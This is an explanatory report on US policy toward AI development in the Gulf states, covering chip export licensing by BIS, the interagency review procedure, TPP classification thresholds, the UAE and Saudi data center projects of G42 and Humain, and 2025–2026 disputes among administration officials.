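# US policy toward AI development in the Gulf states: the main instruments and actors

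## What the Gulf states are building and why it depends on the United States

The United States uses export rules, government agreements, investment reviews and defense ties to influence who in the Gulf states obtains advanced AI chips, and on what terms. The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The most important for AI are the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have both made it central to their national development strategies, as Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley note in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*. Both countries plan gigawatt-scale data centers and need American chips to fill them. Since late 2023, US rules have required a government license for most shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf, though a July 2026 rule exempts approved buyers in the UAE.

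### Chips, data centers and computing capacity

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first developed for video games, and the California company Nvidia sells most of them. An AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text or images, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times.

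A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would then need 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 950 years, while ten thousand chips sharing the work without loss would take five weeks. Each use of the trained model takes much less computation, roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer would occupy one chip for about a second. A billion such answers a day would still require more than 11,000 chips running around the clock, and more in practice, because chips usually work less efficiently when answering than when training.

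A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses these chips in servers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The industry usually states a site's computing capacity as the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt can power about a million homes, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*.

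The number of chips a gigawatt can support depends on the chip model. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, estimated in May 2025 that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Economy Middle East's *Sheikh Mohamed, Trump launch largest AI campus outside US*. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A Saudi plan from October 2026 for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts implies around 3 kilowatts per GPU, if both figures describe the same capacity. On these estimates, a gigawatt supports roughly 300,000 to 500,000 chips.

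### The companies and funds

G42 is the main AI company of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds the UAE's capital and most of its oil. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. American officials who discuss chip security with the UAE may therefore deal with the same man as American companies that sell to G42.

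MGX is Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company. G42 and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, founded it in 2024 with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. Much of its money goes to the United States. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain 2026) describes a planned investment of about $7 billion in Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. MGX also joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a $30 billion venture to finance data centers, most of them American. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined that venture in 2025. Investment has also gone the other way, with Microsoft agreeing in April 2024 to put $1.5 billion into G42 for a minority stake.

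A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money, which in the Gulf comes mostly from oil and gas. The government of Abu Dhabi owns Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and Sheikh Tahnoon became chairman of the latter in 2023. Qatar owns the Qatar Investment Authority, and Kuwait owns the Kuwait Investment Authority. Saudi Arabia owns the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. These funds matter to US policy chiefly because they buy stakes in American technology companies.

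Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The crown prince launched it in May 2025, the week President Trump visited the kingdom. The announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (FARA, 2025), is filed in the US register of foreign agents. PIF at first owned all of Humain, but since November 2026 it has held 51% and the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, 49%, Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Aramco is contributing the $2.6 billion in 2026, in addition to computing equipment and other digital assets. Humain was also preparing a share offering and seeking billions in new outside capital while the kingdom reined in spending, Hancock (2026) wrote in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*.

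### The announced projects

The largest project is a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, which President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled on May 15, 2025. G42 is to build it, and several American companies are to help operate it. The computing resources are for US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The project is part of the May 2025 framework, a wider US-UAE agreement on AI cooperation. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

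Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a single 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The partners announced it a week after the campus, and *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the Emirati president's website mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes how they divided the work. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco supplies the networking and security, and SoftBank is also a partner. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026.

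The UAE may not build the whole campus on a single site. A war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plan, and four of them said it would probably build a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses and underground construction. Two of those briefed on the plans expected the first phase to continue at its current site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

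Hussain describes a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE each year. At 2 to 3 kilowatts apiece, each year's chips would draw a gigawatt or more. The export approvals of November 2025 were far smaller. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, they allowed G42 and Humain up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, which would draw roughly a tenth of a gigawatt per company.

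Humain aims for 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Its plans include:

- **Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast:** Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- **xAI:** Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain in November 2025, to run on Nvidia chips. Humain said that week that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips in all.
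- **Nvidia:** The October 2026 plan for 84 megawatts starts in the fourth quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to have 50 megawatts of it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The 3 gigawatts presumably includes the individual sites, so these numbers cannot be added to get a total. They also do not measure how much the companies have built.

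### What each side brings

The Gulf states offer power, money, land and a useful location. The Abu Dhabi plan draws on nuclear, solar and gas generation. According to the Commerce Department, nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for cloud services to respond without much delay. State funds can also pay for construction that would strain private companies' finances. The war has weakened the case for the location. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and services were still disrupted in September.

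The Gulf states rely first on American chip designs. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but US export rules still apply to the chips. Humain has also signed partnerships with Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Qualcomm, as well as with Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). American companies also supply many of the leading models, and in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the country.

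The American capital market also lets Gulf states invest on a scale that few other economies could absorb. In March 2025, the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The US government's July 2026 export rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), put the value of Emirati direct investment at already over $1 trillion.

Military protection is the oldest part of the relationship. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and keeps troops at Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi. The Stargate UAE site is near that base, which Iran has targeted during the war.

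American companies and the Gulf states depend on each other, but the Gulf states depend more. American companies can raise money and find sites elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly and at higher cost. The Gulf companies have no comparable second source of chips. China is the obvious alternative, but the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. Much of the Gulf's plan therefore depends on one supplier. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals would hold because they are based on agreements between governments, but that the relationship would lose its main driver.

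### What worries Washington

The main US concern is that China will gain the use of chips it is barred from buying. Someone could smuggle the chips out of the Gulf, which export officials call diversion, or a Chinese company could rent them remotely while they stay there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2026), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules on civilian and dual-use goods, began requiring licenses for chip exports to the Gulf in 2023 because of the first risk. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* says the countries added that year pose a heightened risk of diversion to China and gives the UAE as its example. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists all six Gulf states among them. BIS addressed the second risk in November 2026 with a rule on data centers in third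 countries.

The other worry is where the computing capacity is located. A cluster in Abu Dhabi is under another government's jurisdiction, is within range of Iranian missiles, and uses chips that could have gone to American sites. Dent and Rumley warn, however, that too protective a policy could drive Gulf countries to the markets of US adversaries.

### Timeline

The entries on export rules also draw on Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). "Advanced computing items" are the AI chips, and the servers containing them, that US rules control most tightly.

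| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | BIS rule extending chip licensing to the Gulf states takes effect | Gibson Dunn; ArentFox Schiff |
| April 2024 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1.5 billion in G42 | Hussain |
| September 2024 | United States names the UAE a Major Defense Partner | Federal Register |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Morrison Foerster |
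| March 2025 | UAE commits to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States | Hussain |
| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launches Humain | Abdel Azim |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Federal Register; Morrison Foerster |
| May 15, 2025 | United States and UAE announce the May 2025 framework and the 5-gigawatt campus | Commerce Department |
| May 22, 2025 | G42 and its partners announce Stargate UAE | mohamedbinzayed.ae |
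| November 19, 2025 | Commerce Department authorizes up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain | Hancock |
| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damage Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain | The Straits Times |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that exports of advanced computing items to Chinese-headquartered companies need a license wherever those companies are located | BIS |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS rule lets approved buyers in the UAE receive advanced computing items without a license | Federal Register |
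| November 19, 2026 | BIS rule on remote use of chips by Chinese companies takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

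## Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department decides whether a company may ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can object, and the President has final authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the power to control exports of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) and assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Commerce. During 2025 and 2026, President Trump and his senior advisers made more of the important decisions themselves. In November 2026, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote an export rule that Commerce issued.

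### The offices and the people who hold them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses export licenses. It also writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which goods need a license and for which destinations, users and uses. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, runs BIS and reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

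Lutnick and Kessler were both still in office in early December 2026, though critics inside and outside the administration had spent the past month accusing them of protecting Nvidia's sales. Reuters reported on November 12 that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*. Four days later, Arcand (2026) reported in *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* that Trump had no plans to replace him. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around export limits. The Commerce Department denies this, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy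 Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

Marco Rubio is both Secretary of State and national security adviser. As adviser he runs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates the departments for the President and prepares his decisions. Caputo and Curi's (2026) account of the administration's arguments over chip exports, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, names most of the other important officials.

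| Office | Holder | Role in chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump | Hears the last appeal on a license and can direct the departments |
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio, who replaced Mike Waltz in May 2025 | Runs the NSC staff; no vote on licenses |
| Secretary of Commerce | Howard Lutnick | Issues licenses and export rules; chairs the cabinet-level review board |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security | Jeffrey Kessler | Runs BIS |
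| Secretary of State | Marco Rubio | Votes on disputed licenses; seeks assurances from foreign governments |
| Secretary of Defense | Pete Hegseth | Votes on disputed licenses |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Scott Bessent | Chairs CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments in US businesses; no vote on licenses |
| US Trade Representative | Jamieson Greer | Negotiates trade agreements; no vote on licenses |
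| Director of National Intelligence | Jay Clayton; Tulsi Gabbard held the post in 2025 | Oversees the intelligence agencies; no vote on licenses |

The Energy Department also votes on disputed licenses, although its main concern is nuclear technology.

### How the departments review a license

The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995). Clinton later amended the order three times, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The current procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the EAR.

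Suppose an American company wants to ship Nvidia servers to Humain in Saudi Arabia. It applies to BIS, which starts the clock by registering the application in its electronic system. If the departments disagree at every stage, the review then runs as follows:

1. By day 9, BIS checks the application and refers it to State, Defense and Energy. Each may review any application, though a department can tell BIS to handle some types without it.
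2. By day 39, each department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it sends nothing within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. By day 53, the chair of the Operating Committee decides. Representatives of the four departments sit on this committee, but the chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, makes the decision alone.
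4. By day 69, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote. Its members are assistant secretaries. A dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to it, in a letter from an official whom the Senate has confirmed, and the committee has 11 days to decide.
5. By day 85, the Export Administration Review Board decides, also by majority vote. This is the cabinet-level board, and the time limits are again 5 and 11 days. The head of the dissenting department must make the appeal.
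6. By day 90, the head of a department that still disagrees can appeal to the President. The order sets no deadline for his decision.

Most applications need only the first two stages if the departments agree. The order originally gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies attend the committees' meetings without voting. BIS must consider any available intelligence about the parties when it reviews an application.

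A review can last much longer than 90 days because the clock stops while the applicant gathers information a department has requested, while US officials check the buyer's identity and reliability, and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government. It also stops whenever the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the applicant agree to a delay, for example to negotiate conditions. These pauses are especially likely for a large Gulf data center, where the buyer is often a state-backed company and the license carries security conditions. The stated limits are also somewhat loose, since BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes the chair's 14-day limit as an average, and the executive order gives applicants no right to sue over a missed deadline.

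Commerce has the most ways to delay a license, since it registers the application, deals with the applicant and announces the result. The three other departments can slow a license by asking for more information or by appealing, but they cannot stop one by staying silent. The chair of the Operating Committee can approve a license that all three oppose, so they have to appeal if they want to win. At the next two levels, they can outvote Commerce.

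The Treasury has no vote on the board, but it can get a license onto the agenda, because the order requires the Secretary of Commerce to refer a case to the board when the head of any interested department asks. Rubio's position is stronger than the order's drafters probably intended. As Secretary of State he can appeal a license decision to the President, and as national security adviser he runs the staff that would brief the President on the appeal.

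This procedure covers only license applications, so it does not govern how the administration writes export rules or apply when a rule removes the need for a license. State, Defense and Energy therefore have no application to review when chips go to the UAE buyers approved under the July 2026 rule. Companies that want to join the list of approved buyers ask BIS for an advisory opinion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

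### What the departments want

Commerce promotes American exports but also restricts some of them, and these aims conflict when a rich buyer wants sensitive technology. In license reviews, Defense concentrates on goods that the Export Administration Regulations control for national security or regional stability. State covers those categories too, along with missile technology, nuclear proliferation and sanctions. Advanced AI chips are controlled for regional stability, so Defense and State have more reason to contest a chip license than Energy, which also reviews licenses.

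The departments do not publish their recommendations, and most evidence of their disagreements over the Gulf comes from press reports and officials' remarks. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) uses these to explain why chip exports to the region moved so slowly after Trump's visit in May 2025. Commerce reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and attached security and reporting requirements. The State Department hinted that it still had concerns about transferring sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Intelligence agencies had warned about the UAE's wider relationship with China, and members of Congress repeated the warnings.

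In November 2025, Commerce approved 35,000 chips for G42, which had sought 100,000 a year. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by the time of the July 2026 rule. That rule gave G42 temporary authorization for much of what the reviews had held up.

The President, who sits at the top of the appeals process, has a family business tie to Sheikh Tahnoon, the man who controls G42. Just Security points out that the 2025 approvals came after Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The order of events does not prove that the investment affected the decision.

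### The shift toward the White House

Trump's team made the largest decisions about the Gulf outside the license process. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, two days before Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis. Without a general system, a country's access to chips depends more on what its government can negotiate, and Gulf rulers most want to negotiate with the President.

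A dispute over a company in Singapore showed that the President still needs Commerce to carry out his decisions. The company, Megaspeed International, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of them in about two years, according to Bragg (2026) in *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal*, and US authorities have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed says it takes US export law seriously and that there was no evidence of illegal shipments to China.

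Bessent said on television on November 13 that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive specified US goods. He said Commerce "has the pen." *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called his remarks an unusually public rebuke. Under the EAR, a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies to the list by majority vote. Bessent's side seems to have had the votes, but Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the changes.

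Caputo and Curi interviewed six people with knowledge of the discussions and reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5. Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and Greer argued for the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick reportedly said he would develop options and come back. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

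These accounts are anonymous and come mostly from Lutnick's opponents, but Bessent's public remarks support the main point. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former Commerce officials also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. The argument was about China and Southeast Asia, but the same people decide on chips for the Gulf.

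Ten days after the Oval Office meeting, BIS released its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

Agencies normally present their rules as their own work. BIS did not explain the wording, which may have been Commerce's way of distancing itself from a policy its leaders had resisted. Either way, a department and a White House staff with no vote on export licenses had written a rule that affects data centers across the Gulf, but they still needed BIS to issue it because the EAR are Commerce's regulations.

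### What the companies ask for

Nvidia wants to sell to as many countries as possible, and its most effective lobbyist has been its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for US security, according to Caputo and Curi. He argues that Chinese companies will then keep depending on American technology and have less reason to develop their own. The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% tariff. The same reasoning applies to the Gulf, where the UAE and Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to Huawei.

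Huang's access has since become a liability for the officials who granted it. He resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of affairs with an employee and with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. He was back in charge by November 23, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026). *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to question him about export controls as well as the affair. The FBI and Nvidia's board have also opened investigations.

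AMD, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI also had reason to oppose the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, while the other three mainly want permission to install and use chips in Gulf data centers. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, wrote in January 2025 that the rule would hand most of the global market to Chinese competitors. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the limits on countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. On May 8, Smith, OpenAI's Sam Altman and AMD's Lisa Su told a Senate committee that the United States should want other countries to build on American technology. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

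The companies have different interests in who owns and runs the data centers. Nvidia and AMD earn money from any approved buyer, including G42 and Humain. American cloud companies benefit when the rules favor American operators, as recent ones have. The July 2026 rule approved the UAE subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. The November rule added license requirements for five countries outside the Gulf but exempted qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster.

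Companies can also make their case within the license process. An applicant may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee. If BIS plans to deny a license, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. These channels suit arguments about a particular shipment, such as how a buyer will guard its servers. Decisions about whole countries depend more on access to the President and the cabinet, which few companies have. Musk, who has unusual access, advised Trump on chip controls in November 2026, a year after announcing a data center with Humain that would need American export licenses.

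## When a chip shipment to the Gulf needs a license

Whether a shipment needs an export license depends on how powerful the chips are, which country they are going to and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. If Humain orders 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a data center in Saudi Arabia, the seller needs a license. The same applies to buyers in Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. A sale to the UAE also needs a license unless BIS has approved the recipient and every end user, meaning each party that ultimately receives and uses the chips. These requirements apply only if the chips are subject to US rules, and the chips are made mostly in Taiwan.

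### Why US rules cover chips made in Taiwan

The EAR cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and some foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made AI chip falls under this rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Because chip designers use American design software and the factories in Taiwan use American machines, the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip, whatever the nationality of the company selling it.

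In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei risks violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A Gulf company that bought from Huawei to avoid US licensing would therefore face a different US legal risk.

The rules still apply after delivery. The EAR cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a country. If Humain later sold 1,000 of its chips to another Saudi company, or moved them to Egypt, the sale or move would need its own authorization. Buyers may not know that a server from a Taiwanese assembler falls under US law, so BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell them.

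### How BIS classifies a chip

Most controlled goods have an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, where paragraph "a" covers the more powerful chips and paragraph "b" covers a weaker group. Computers containing these chips are classified under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine other classifications to cover products that contain an AI chip but belong in another category, such as servers with encryption.

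BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula counts each of these as two operations, a multiplication and then an addition. Manufacturers usually do the same, so TPP is normally the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and their TPP is the highest value that any of these gives.

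Some chips can skip zeros in a suitably arranged table of numbers, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. BIS counts only "dense" operations, which don't use this feature. For example, Nvidia's specifications for the main data center version of the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, about 989 trillion, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The other figures below also come from Nvidia's published speeds.

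| Chip | Dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 16 | about 5,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 16 | about 15,800 |
| GB300 (2025), one GPU | 15,000 trillion | 4 | about 60,000 |

The GB300's high total processing performance (TPP) comes from 4-bit arithmetic, although developers have mostly trained models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 3.8 times that of an H100, but at 16 bits it is only about 2.5 times as fast. A limit stated in TPP therefore allows a buyer less training capacity in GB300s than in H100s.

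The thresholds also use "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters. This keeps designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
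| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A100 is just above the main threshold of 4,800, while a GB300 is at more than twelve times that level. No plausible change to the thresholds would exempt the chips that Humain and G42 want from licensing without also exempting nearly all others.

The rules are looser for weaker chips. A chip is outside 3A090 altogether if it has a TPP below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Some other chips qualify for a license exception, which lets exporters ship them without applying for a license under certain conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) created one called Advanced Computing Authorized, which lets exporters send specified chips, mainly the "b" chips and powerful gaming chips, to most of the countries concerned without notifying BIS.

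One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the original 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations in 2023. In February 2025, it corrected its 3A090 table, which had left out the most powerful chips (Federal Register, 2025).

### Where the chips are going and who is buying them

The EAR sort countries into groups by trust and risk. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under US arms embargoes, including China. Advanced computing items need a license for any country in these three groups unless it is also in A:5 or A:6, which are lists of favored countries. All six Gulf states were in D:4 when this requirement began in 2023. Israel was too, but it was exempt because it is also in A:6.

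BIS created country group D:4 to control missile technology and later reused it for AI chips. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, mainly to ease trade in other sensitive goods. Because the chip license requirement was tied to D:4, the move would have ended it for the whole country, so BIS kept the requirement for every buyer it had not approved, as the rule in the Federal Register explains.

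A shipment also needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself is located. In the Gulf, the buyer's headquarters affects the chances of approval more than the need to apply. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for D:4 countries, meaning that reviewers should approve unless they find a reason to refuse. But it set a presumption of denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh.

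US rules on exports to China have since become less strict for older chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. A GB300's TPP is nearly three times that limit.

A company does not need a license just because it is headquartered in the Gulf. Humain could install GB300s in France without a license but would need one for Malaysia, which BIS added to the controlled destinations in November 2026 along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

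The table applies these rules to some possible shipments of GB300s, assuming that no one involved is under other restrictions.

| Buyer and location | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Destination is in D:4 |
| American cloud company in Qatar | Yes | Destination is in D:4, with no exemption for American buyers |
| Approved buyer in the UAE | No | BIS exempts approved buyers |
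| Other company in the UAE | Yes | BIS kept the requirement for them |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Bahrain | Yes, with denial likely | Destination and headquarters |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | American buyers are exempt there |
| Humain in France | No | Neither trigger applies |

Other parts of the EAR can require a license where the table does not. They cover companies on the Entity List, military intelligence users and weapons programs, and they apply even to approved UAE buyers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, so the rules long did not cover remote use. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for chips going to data centers that will rent large amounts of computing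 power to Chinese companies.

### What the application contains and what a license allows

The exporter files the application through BIS's electronic system. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the EAR's instructions as of August 2026, lists the special requirements for AI chips. The exporter must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, which may be conditional on receiving the license, and give the total TPP of each item. BIS encourages the exporter to show the TPP calculation in an accompanying letter. For the Humain order, the total would be 10,000 × 60,000, or 600 million. If the exporter knows that the chips will continue to a third country that also requires a license, it must say so.

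BIS will generally license no more chips than the purchase order specifies, so an exporter cannot obtain a large license in advance and look for customers later. Even if the United States agrees in principle to let the UAE have 500,000 chips a year, someone still has to place an order, arrange a site and apply for that number wherever the license requirement applies.

If the application clears interagency review, the license covers only the transaction described in the application, with the named parties, quantity and use. The exporter must pass any relevant conditions on to the buyer.

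The conditions on large Gulf licenses are mostly confidential. The best published guide to what BIS wants is the security standard it wrote for approved data centers in January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) summarizes the requirements. Operators had to protect the chips in transit and on site, screen staff, defend against cyberattacks and dispose of old equipment securely. They also had to account for every chip at each facility twice a year and could not transfer chips to Chinese companies without permission. To qualify, a company had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. Much of this matches what American officials have wanted from G42, though its own license may be worded differently.

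### How the rules reached their present form

BIS first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, but only to China and Macau, so Chinese buyers could still try to get the chips through other countries. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include the Gulf states, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. After the change took effect that November, each large Gulf data center depended on a licensing decision in Washington.

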